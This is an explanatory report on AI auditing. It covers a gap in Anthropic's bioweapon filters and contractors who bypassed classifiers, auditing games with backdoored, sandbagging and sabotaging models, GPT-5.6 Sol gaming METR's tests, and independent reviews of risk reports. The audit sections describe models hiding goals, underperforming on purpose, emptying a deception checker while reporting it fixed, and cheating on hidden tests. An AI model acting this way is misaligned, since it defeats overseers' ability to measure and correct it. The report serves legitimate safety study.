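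In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a far larger failure of this kind, on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback on the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the biological classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

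The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. The Next Web does not explain what led Anthropic to discover the fault. Without those records, Anthropic could not have found it the easiest way, through a series of alerts about dangerous conversations that nobody had blocked.

Anthropic had left the vetting of these contractors to outside vendors, and many of the vendors' checks were too weak to stop even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. The company acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

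To look for harm afterwards, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message from the contractors that the company still held. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming by others, and 62 came from neither. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found a handful that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

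Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real danger. It reasoned that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks, and most of the conversations during the gap were short. thezvi is less sure that short conversations are safe, because a group that has solved every problem but one might need only a single good answer. That objection is reasonable, although it applies only to people who are already close to having a weapon.

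The review is weakest on red-teamers. Anthropic named red-teaming as a job an attacker might take, and requests for dangerous information would have looked like ordinary work there. Yet staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming conversations that Claude flagged. If a real attacker had produced one of the 378, a random sample of 30 would have had about an 8 per cent chance of including it. The review is decent evidence against widespread misuse, but it could easily have missed one careful attacker.

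The gap also made an earlier safety claim wrong. Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026 while the filters were still off, did not treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In August the company changed its February rating from "very low" to "low". It also warned of an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" and said it hoped the disclosure would prompt other developers to look for the same fault.

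Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, which it could have closed quietly. But the correction came six months after the original claim, and it came from Anthropic itself. METR has reviewed other parts of Anthropic's risk reports. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside audit of the reports, had not asked for one.

### How much a gap in coverage costs

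A filter's protection depends on how well it detects attacks and how much of the traffic it screens. Suppose a filter blocks 95 per cent of the attacks it screens but runs on only 90 per cent of the traffic. If attacks are spread evenly across the traffic, it blocks 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent, of them. The remaining 14.5 per cent get through, nearly three times the 5 per cent that would if the filter ran on all traffic.

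Most of those successful attacks never went through the filter. Out of every 100 attacks, ten arrive where the filter is off, and only 4.5 get past it where it is on. A perfect filter with the same coverage would still miss the first ten, while running the existing filter everywhere would let through only five. A company in this position would therefore block more attacks by finding and filtering the missing tenth of its traffic than by any improvement to the filter itself.

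Attackers also have a reason to look for the uncovered part. The next table shows what happens as more of them find it.

| Share of attacks sent through the uncovered part | Blocked by a 95% filter | Blocked by a 99% filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.5% | 89.1% |
| 30% | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

When half of the attackers use the gap, replacing the 95 per cent filter with a much better one raises overall protection by only two percentage points, and when all of them use it, the quality of the filter makes no difference. The size of the gap hardly matters either, because everyone who knows about a single unguarded route can use it.

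These percentages are invented, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of its traffic the contractors produced. The even spread may also be too pessimistic. An attacker would have had to learn that the filters were off and then get hired, and most people who wanted dangerous information probably never thought of it. But a red-teamer who kept getting answers to forbidden questions had a good chance of noticing.

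A second incident on the same platforms shows that people go around safeguards. Acting on an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic found that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic shut off this access within 90 minutes of learning about it. thezvi considers it unlikely that anyone used it for biological weapons, but he suspects there is a good chance that someone who claims to have beaten a classifier just avoided it.

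Bounty programmes and expert tests like the one on GPT-5.5 would probably not have found the contractor gap, because their participants attack a system whose filters are supposed to be on. Finding it would have required listing every route to the model and checking each one. For example, a company could train the classifier to flag a harmless test phrase, send that phrase through every route each day, and raise an alarm whenever it isn't flagged. This test is simple, but someone has to be responsible for running it.

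## Four teams search for a hidden objective: what auditors can find with different access

Nobody knows how many faults like Anthropic's eleven-month filter gap remain undiscovered, so researchers use an auditing game to measure auditors' skill. One team plants a fault in a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, March 2025) describes an auditing game that Anthropic ran with four teams. Three of the teams found the goal that the model had learned to keep secret.

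### How Anthropic planted and hid the goal

Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models have biases, so a chatbot can learn to write answers that score well instead of answers people would prefer. The goal Anthropic planted was an extreme version of this problem. The model tried to write whatever reward models would score highly, even if it made the answer worse for the user.

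Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model in the same three stages. They first trained an ordinary model on machine-written documents describing 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, answers that recommend films, and numbers with needless decimal places.

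In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on all but five of these biases. The model began to exploit those five as well, which suggests that it had learned the general goal of pleasing reward models and not only the specific biases it was trained on.

In the last stage, the model learned to resist interrogation. One of the biases was that reward models give very low scores to any answer admitting that this kind of training has flaws, so hiding the goal was also a way of pursuing it. Before this stage, the rebuilt model readily told a curious user that its strange habits came from biases in its training, but afterwards it said it just found the habits helpful. It almost never confessed, even to an automated interrogator that already knew the hidden goal.

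### Why the training data mattered so much

Between them, the four teams used behavioural tests, interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal activity) and searches of the training data. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team that failed was the one without them.

Four teams are too few to prove that access made the difference. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as less skilled members, there was a one in four chance it would be the team without the data. But it is easy to see why the data helped. It included the documents that had taught the model about the biases, so a team that searched for one of the model's odd habits could find a description of the whole scheme.

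If a model picks up a bad goal from thousands of small rewards, there may be no document describing that goal for an auditor to find. The teams also knew that the model had a hidden goal, whereas a real auditor has to decide whether anything is wrong. Three of the four teams succeeded, but for both reasons the same teams would probably do worse with an ordinary commercial model.

Even the interpretability work benefited from the data. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to label, and Anthropic had trained this one on the planted documents. In the replication, a standard sparse autoencoder that wasn't trained on those documents still contained a feature that became active when the model exploited a bias. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and said they were unsure whether the feature would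 have helped a team that didn't.

Someone who can only exchange text with the model can also prompt it to take another role. A model that conceals information as an assistant may reveal it when writing the user's next message or continuing a passage about "the assistant". In Anthropic's original model, writing the user's message revealed something about the biases in 1.2 per cent of attempts, and continuing the passage did so in 11.4 per cent. Both methods essentially failed on the rebuilt model because they relied on a weakness in the original concealment training, which a somewhat different training process removed.

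### AI agents as auditors

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Researchers can run AI agents on the same game many times, starting afresh each time, and so measure their success rates properly.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) tested an AI agent on the same hidden-goal game, giving it chat, data-search and interpretability tools. The agent won 13 per cent of the time. It tended to settle on an early guess, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. As with the human teams, searching the training data was one of the main things that helped the agent win. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

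Another of Anthropic's agents did better at a narrower job. Researchers told it which behaviour to look for, and in 88 per cent of runs it built a test that distinguished models with that behaviour from models without it. A third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a human had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

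In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a much wider range of faults. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model to deny it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

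With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by using another model to write many different texts for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools for examining the model's internals helped a little on the easiest models, but they made the agent slightly worse on average on models with the stronger training against confessing.

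How easy a model was to audit depended heavily on how it had learned its behaviour. Models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour were the easiest, and models that had learned from example conversations were the hardest. On the hardest models, the average success rate across all tools was about 22 per cent, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The model in Anthropic's original game had learned about its biases from documents, which is another reason not to expect three out of four teams to succeed elsewhere.

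Better tools did not reliably lead to better audits. In two thirds of the runs that offered a simpler version of the text-continuation tool, the agent never used it. In other runs, the agent followed false leads from a tool. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent misread this as sycophancy even though it had summaries describing the pattern. Audits therefore need people or agents who can use the methods well, and publishing a method doesn't supply them. More capable agents may use the tools better.

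Even 58 per cent is generous, because the agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. Every model in the benchmark also contained something to find, so the agent was never penalised for suspecting a model that didn't. A real auditor who gave a company ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, would soon have trouble getting anyone to investigate the correct one.

### Harmless oddities and open sabotage

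*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that also tested whether auditors would raise false alarms. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations prepared five models. Two sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on some tests. The other three did not, but could have strange habits, such as switching languages, that might make an auditor suspicious.

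The auditing team spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified only one correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging. Coin tosses would have classified 2.5 correctly on average. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two correctly.

The training was more useful than this score suggests. Showing a sandbagging model a single correct answer was enough to restore its full performance on that test. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so the auditors still couldn't tell the two kinds apart. But a company choosing safeguards mainly needs to know what a model can do, and it can learn that without knowing whether the model was hiding its ability. Taylor and colleagues warn that models that sandbag for reasons of their own may be harder to restore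 to full performance than these artificial ones.

Auditors did far better in a game that Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues ran at Anthropic (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). Three of the five models in the game had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work. When one of them had to repair a program that checks AI outputs for deception, it emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that it had fixed the problem. An auditing agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher used the results to classify all five models correctly within two hours.

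The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but the agent lost this evidence when it summarised and averaged thousands of records. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. He also does this job in Anthropic's real audits, so he knew the tools and the company's models well.

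Skill and access may explain part of the contrast with the sandbagging game, but concealment probably explains more. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and one wrote about its "hidden goal" in its reasoning. Anthropic's result is good evidence that its audits would catch a model that sabotages openly, but little evidence that they would catch one that hides its sabotage or recognises the audit as a test.

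### Three levels of access

Most of these auditors had more access than an outside organisation normally gets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels so that companies, auditors and governments can say exactly what access an auditor had. They connect the levels to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not say clearly what that means.

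| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Questions and answers, chain of thought, versions without safety training, and the option to turn classifiers off | Topics included in and excluded from the training data, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | AL1, plus further training on the auditor's own data and the probabilities behind each word | AL1, plus the methods used in internal tests | At least 20 business days |
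| AL3 (white-box) | AL2, plus full access to the model's internal activity and its classifiers | AL2, plus a detailed breakdown of the training data and full reports of internal tests | More than 20 business days |

In their view, AL1 is the minimum under the Code and may be enough for a small update. They recommend AL2 for a large jump in capability and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

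The auditing games give some idea of what an auditor loses at each level. Training a model to reveal its full ability, the most useful method in the sandbagging game, requires AL2, and full use of interpretability tools requires AL3. An auditor at AL2 would learn which topics the training data covered but would not see the data itself, much like the team that failed to find the goal Anthropic had hidden in its model.

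In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had told outsiders more about its training data than AL1 requires. They also knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, one whose internal workings the company keeps private. The methods that worked best in Anthropic's own game were therefore mostly unavailable to independent auditors.

Companies have some reason to be careful. An evaluator who can see the probabilities behind a model's words may be able to work out details of its design, and leaked knowledge of a classifier's weaknesses would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies could control most of these risks by having auditors work on site or through a restricted interface, and that AL2 is within reach today. They seem right about AL2, since companies have already offered parts of it, but the case for AL3 is less certain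 because nobody has tried it with an outside auditor.

Companies have often given auditors less time than even AL1 requires. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A year later SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests the biological capabilities of AI models, agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra and received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. It had to narrow its assessment.

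The sandbagging game suggests how little this is. If its three or four auditors shared the first 160 hours equally, each worked for about five to seven full days, and together they got one model out of five right. Looking for capabilities, as SecureBio did, may be easier than looking for deception, but if a model hid its capabilities, SecureBio would have to look for deception too.

### Eleven hours or more than 270

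A measurement can also fail even when the auditor has good access and the model's misbehaviour is easy to see. In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a version without guardrails, and the raw chain of thought.

METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to learn about secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts to cheat.

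| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

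None of the scoring rules measures what matters for safety. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Breaking into a test also takes skill that could be dangerous outside the test. But counting cheating as success would credit Sol with long software projects it never carried out.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but METR, an outside evaluator, had to rely partly on the company's figures because of a gap in its own measurement.

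METR found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had detected incidents inside the company and told METR about them, which suggested to METR that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. The auditing games are a reason to be cautious about this inference, because auditors caught every saboteur that didn't try to hide but often missed models that had learned to hide. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It thinks ordinary pre-release testing can't settle whether they have, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

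OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to review and approve METR's post before publication, because METR had received confidential information. METR says both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check for confidential material and not judge the conclusions. It also says the review did not change the conclusions or the tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

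There is no sign that OpenAI misused this power, but it still makes a favourable report less informative, since readers can't know whether an unfavourable one would have been published. Companies can give up the power and still protect confidential information. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, by October 2026 Anthropic let some evaluators publish without its approval, though those with the least access still needed permission.

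## METR's reviews of Anthropic and the dispute over auditors' access

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed all or part of four Anthropic risk reports and ran its own investigation. This repeated work gave it a chance to learn whether Anthropic acts on criticism. METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about the level of risk each time, but its criticism of the supporting arguments grew sharper.

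### The trial run in October 2025

Anthropic wrote the first report as practice for later ones. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. The report examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding a backdoor in code or poisoning the training data of its successors. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable on long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

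For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR also interviewed key employees and had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions the report's argument depended on. METR asked how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

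METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Its main objection was to Anthropic's argument that a model planning something complicated would leave traces in its chain of thought. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down. It considered this unlikely in Opus 4, whose abilities were limited anyway. The objection is stronger for later models that write down less of their reasoning, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

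Anthropic's report improved during METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, some of them new. At least half of the original significant issues were therefore gone, many because Anthropic had revised its text. These revisions corrected the report's argument but did not change the models. METR also recommended changes that could reduce risk directly, including incident tracking, additional tests and filtering of the training data.

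Anthropic asked METR to publicly assess its redactions, which gave readers some protection against a company that hides inconvenient facts by calling them trade secrets. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and found the cuts small, clearly marked and reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a note saying that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4. Anthropic kept the estimate itself secret, so readers couldn't check it.

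### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

The next review, in March 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again claimed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) read an unredacted report, including five passages withheld from the public, and used its own measurements of the model's abilities.

METR agreed with the claim but thought several steps in the argument for it were weak. Evaluation awareness might have made the model look better in Anthropic's alignment tests than it was. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It was more confident in the claim because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

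Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, three weeks after the original. METR reviewed both versions and told readers to rely on its review of the original. This is sensible, because a company that could replace the reviewed text with a corrected version would appear to have made no mistakes.

In May METR reviewed a different argument, which Anthropic had made in its February risk report. Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. AI that does research and development by itself could help create still more powerful AI, or weapons, faster than people could respond. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people used the model. It also gave METR additional non-public material, and METR could use what it had learned in an earlier review.

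METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one of the survey questions as a no. Suppose 20 researchers are asked whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and 19 say no while one leaves the question blank. Counting the blank as a no barely changes the statistics. If the respondents are a random sample, 19 noes are compatible with up to 15 per cent of all researchers thinking the answer is yes (at 95 per cent confidence), and 20 noes with up to 14 per cent. But the person who left the question blank may have been the one with doubts, and if the survey is meant to show that nobody sees a danger, a single yes is the answer most worth investigating.

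The survey would have been unreliable even with the correct count. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. A larger gap in Anthropic's reasoning was that it focused on whether AI could automate research completely, even though AI that does only part of the work might already speed it up a great deal.

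METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had to rely solely on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* repeated this criticism for the version with Anthropic's planned changes, so the changes had not fixed the argument.

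Both spring reviews also relied on what had happened since the model's release. Weeks of use without disaster are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model. If a model could do serious damage on its first day, or inside the company before release, a review that depends on such evidence would come too late.

According to METR's list of its work, in March a METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This kind of access gave Anthropic something more definite to fix than a review of its arguments, which may lead only to a better report.

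That spring METR also tried to assess several companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to stop them. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact information about themselves. Until they approved the use of that information, they could also withdraw without METR telling anyone. METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations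 with the companies affected its judgement calls. This candour is helpful, but what METR acknowledged also means that readers could learn little from the report about which of the four companies was most dangerous.

### Measuring Anthropic's acceleration

Anthropic's next risk report, a 186-page document published on 14 August 2026, covered February to July. According to rud.is, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its models were nearing the top scores on its best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed.

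METR reviewed the report in two parts. The first, in October, covered misalignment. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The second, on automated research, came out on 5 November. METR had read the public report and a private version, and had seen other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes its verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR said that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from giving more detailed estimates.

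On the same day, METR published the results of its own investigation, which it had carried out at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It wanted to know how much faster the company's models were improving, how much of that was due to AI, and whether anything would stop the trend. According to thezvi, Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, records of the code written, and about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics. Two of the Anthropic researchers who knew most about the question met METR frequently and helped with the analysis.

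METR based its main estimate on an index that combines many test results into one score. It compared how fast Anthropic's score had risen before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement was a little more cautious. It thought the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some reasons for doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster. On the other hand, the estimate could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

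METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI, though this estimate was very uncertain. If these numbers are right, they are easier to reconcile with Anthropic's August statement than one would think from the headlines. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would be running at 1.18 times the old rate, and AI would be making it about 1.6 times as fast as that (1.9 ÷ 1.18), which is still less than twice as fast. The calculation doesn't show that the criticism in METR's review was wrong, because the estimate describes October and the criticism may have rested on evidence that METR could not publish. But Anthropic may have given an accurate number while leaving readers with too mild an impression.

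Anthropic's September estimates of the speed-up were lower than METR's. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 times or more, as thezvi notes, and the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, put it at about 1.7. According to Infobae, METR explained that its figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released. All three figures fit within METR's margin of error, so they don't contradict each other. Outsiders could not have found the faster pace themselves. As thezvi points out, someone who saw only the public models could argue that Mythos had been a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate.

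In September Anthropic also announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI development tasks. This percentage can't be converted into a speed. If it refers to working time, and Claude finished those tasks instantly while everything else took as long as before, development would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Help with the other tasks could make the real speedup much higher. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

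Staff surveys gave the most dramatic but least reliable numbers. In informal polls on the company's Slack, people using the best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. In a separate METR survey, 349 technical workers typically thought AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR doubted even that estimate.

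### What Anthropic kept from the public

Anthropic heavily redacted METR's report, which had been about 100 pages long. The redactions included the analysis of what might slow progress down, so METR could say that it had seen no serious bottleneck for the next 12 months, but could not explain why. The missing explanation is more important because METR's view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic had also refused a few of METR's requests for data.

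The redactions in October 2025 had been small, and METR thought they struck a fair balance. This time METR said that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. That judgement still deserves to be taken seriously, because thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the team seems to have changed its mind because of the data.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would worsen the risks METR was concerned about. His concern is reasonable, because a full account of how AI speeds up research would also show others how to do it. But this is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, and it applies less to a government. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted audit and giving the full version to the company's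 board and, in some cases, to regulators. thezvi goes further and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

The findings could have consequences under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's Ajeya Cotra said the company seemed to have crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood under the policy.

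METR's reviews have also been taking longer to appear. The first came out on the same day as the report it examined, while the two reviews of the August report took 67 and 83 days. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, 83 days bring as much progress as 158 days used to. Anthropic finished training two more models in that time. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and want auditors to withdraw a conclusion automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold.

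### Moving the evaluators inside

An embedded evaluator works inside a company, with continuing access to its staff and systems, and so would not have to wait for a finished report. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. Embedded evaluators were the part of his proposal that Anthropic could carry out without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at his company too.

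On 15 October, Anthropic announced its arrangement, which has three tiers of access. According to CNA, six METR employees received company hardware, office space, and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. McCandlish said that METR's study of acceleration had begun much earlier and was separate from this arrangement, which explains why Anthropic could remove so much of the study three weeks after announcing more generous terms.

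OpenAI followed in November by signing a safety agreement with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

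| | METR's acceleration study at Anthropic | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The pace of AI research and what drives it | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A set topic for each organisation |
| Access to systems | Data that Anthropic supplied | Much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Models, code, data and monitoring systems, depending on the topic |
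| Access to staff | About 15 interviews | Office space at the company | Selected staff, and no access to internal Slack |
| What the company may redact | Anything non-public | Limited areas such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | Confidential information |

Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Apollo's assessors have to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who contacts them and is not on the approved list. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers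 OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

OpenAI answered that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and they can use a set procedure to get a statement from OpenAI about something they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

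OpenAI has a reasonable case on technical access. Its assessors may receive source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training, which is more than most auditors had in the games described in the previous section. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. Goodfire will have much of that access if it can examine the inside of a model as it trains. However, OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience" for that work, so Goodfire is partly acting as a technical consultant.

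The restrictions on talking to people are harder to defend. Anthropic's eleven-month filter gap came from a software setting that nobody had thought to check, and an assessor who had to request each document would have needed to guess that the problem existed. An engineer might mention such a problem in conversation or on Slack. Von Arx similarly says that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An employee with bad news may also hesitate to share it if OpenAI has to know about the conversation first. OpenAI could protect its secrets by limiting what assessors may publish, as it already does, without restricting whom they talk to.

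### Where the two programmes stand on the assurance scale

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on the company and mainly study one system. In January 2026 they regarded this level as the best of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models.

AAL-2, the proposed near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of risk across the whole company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

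METR's reviews of the risk reports fit AAL-1 fairly well, even though some of them drew on interviews and much confidential material. METR checked an argument that Anthropic had written, and relied mostly on evidence that Anthropic had chosen to share. The acceleration study went further, because METR set the question and gathered evidence from across the company. However, it covered only one subject, and Anthropic decided which data to release.

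The embedded team at Anthropic has the access it would need for AAL-2. Whether it reaches that level depends on how much its six members can examine, since the scale also covers information security and computing hardware. It also depends on whether Anthropic keeps to its limits on redaction when a finding is embarrassing. Even then, the team could not rule out deliberate deception, because it sees roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, and managers could hide information from both.

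OpenAI's programme is closer to AAL-1, though it gives deeper technical access than that level requires. Four narrow assessments do not add up to an assessment of the company, because a problem can be outside the scope of all four. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to adjust their scope as problems emerge, which is difficult when each assessor has a set topic and a list of approved contacts. California's attorney general has accused OpenAI of an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, and none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether that is true.

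## Who chooses and pays the auditor: a randomised trial in Gujarat and New York's AI audit law

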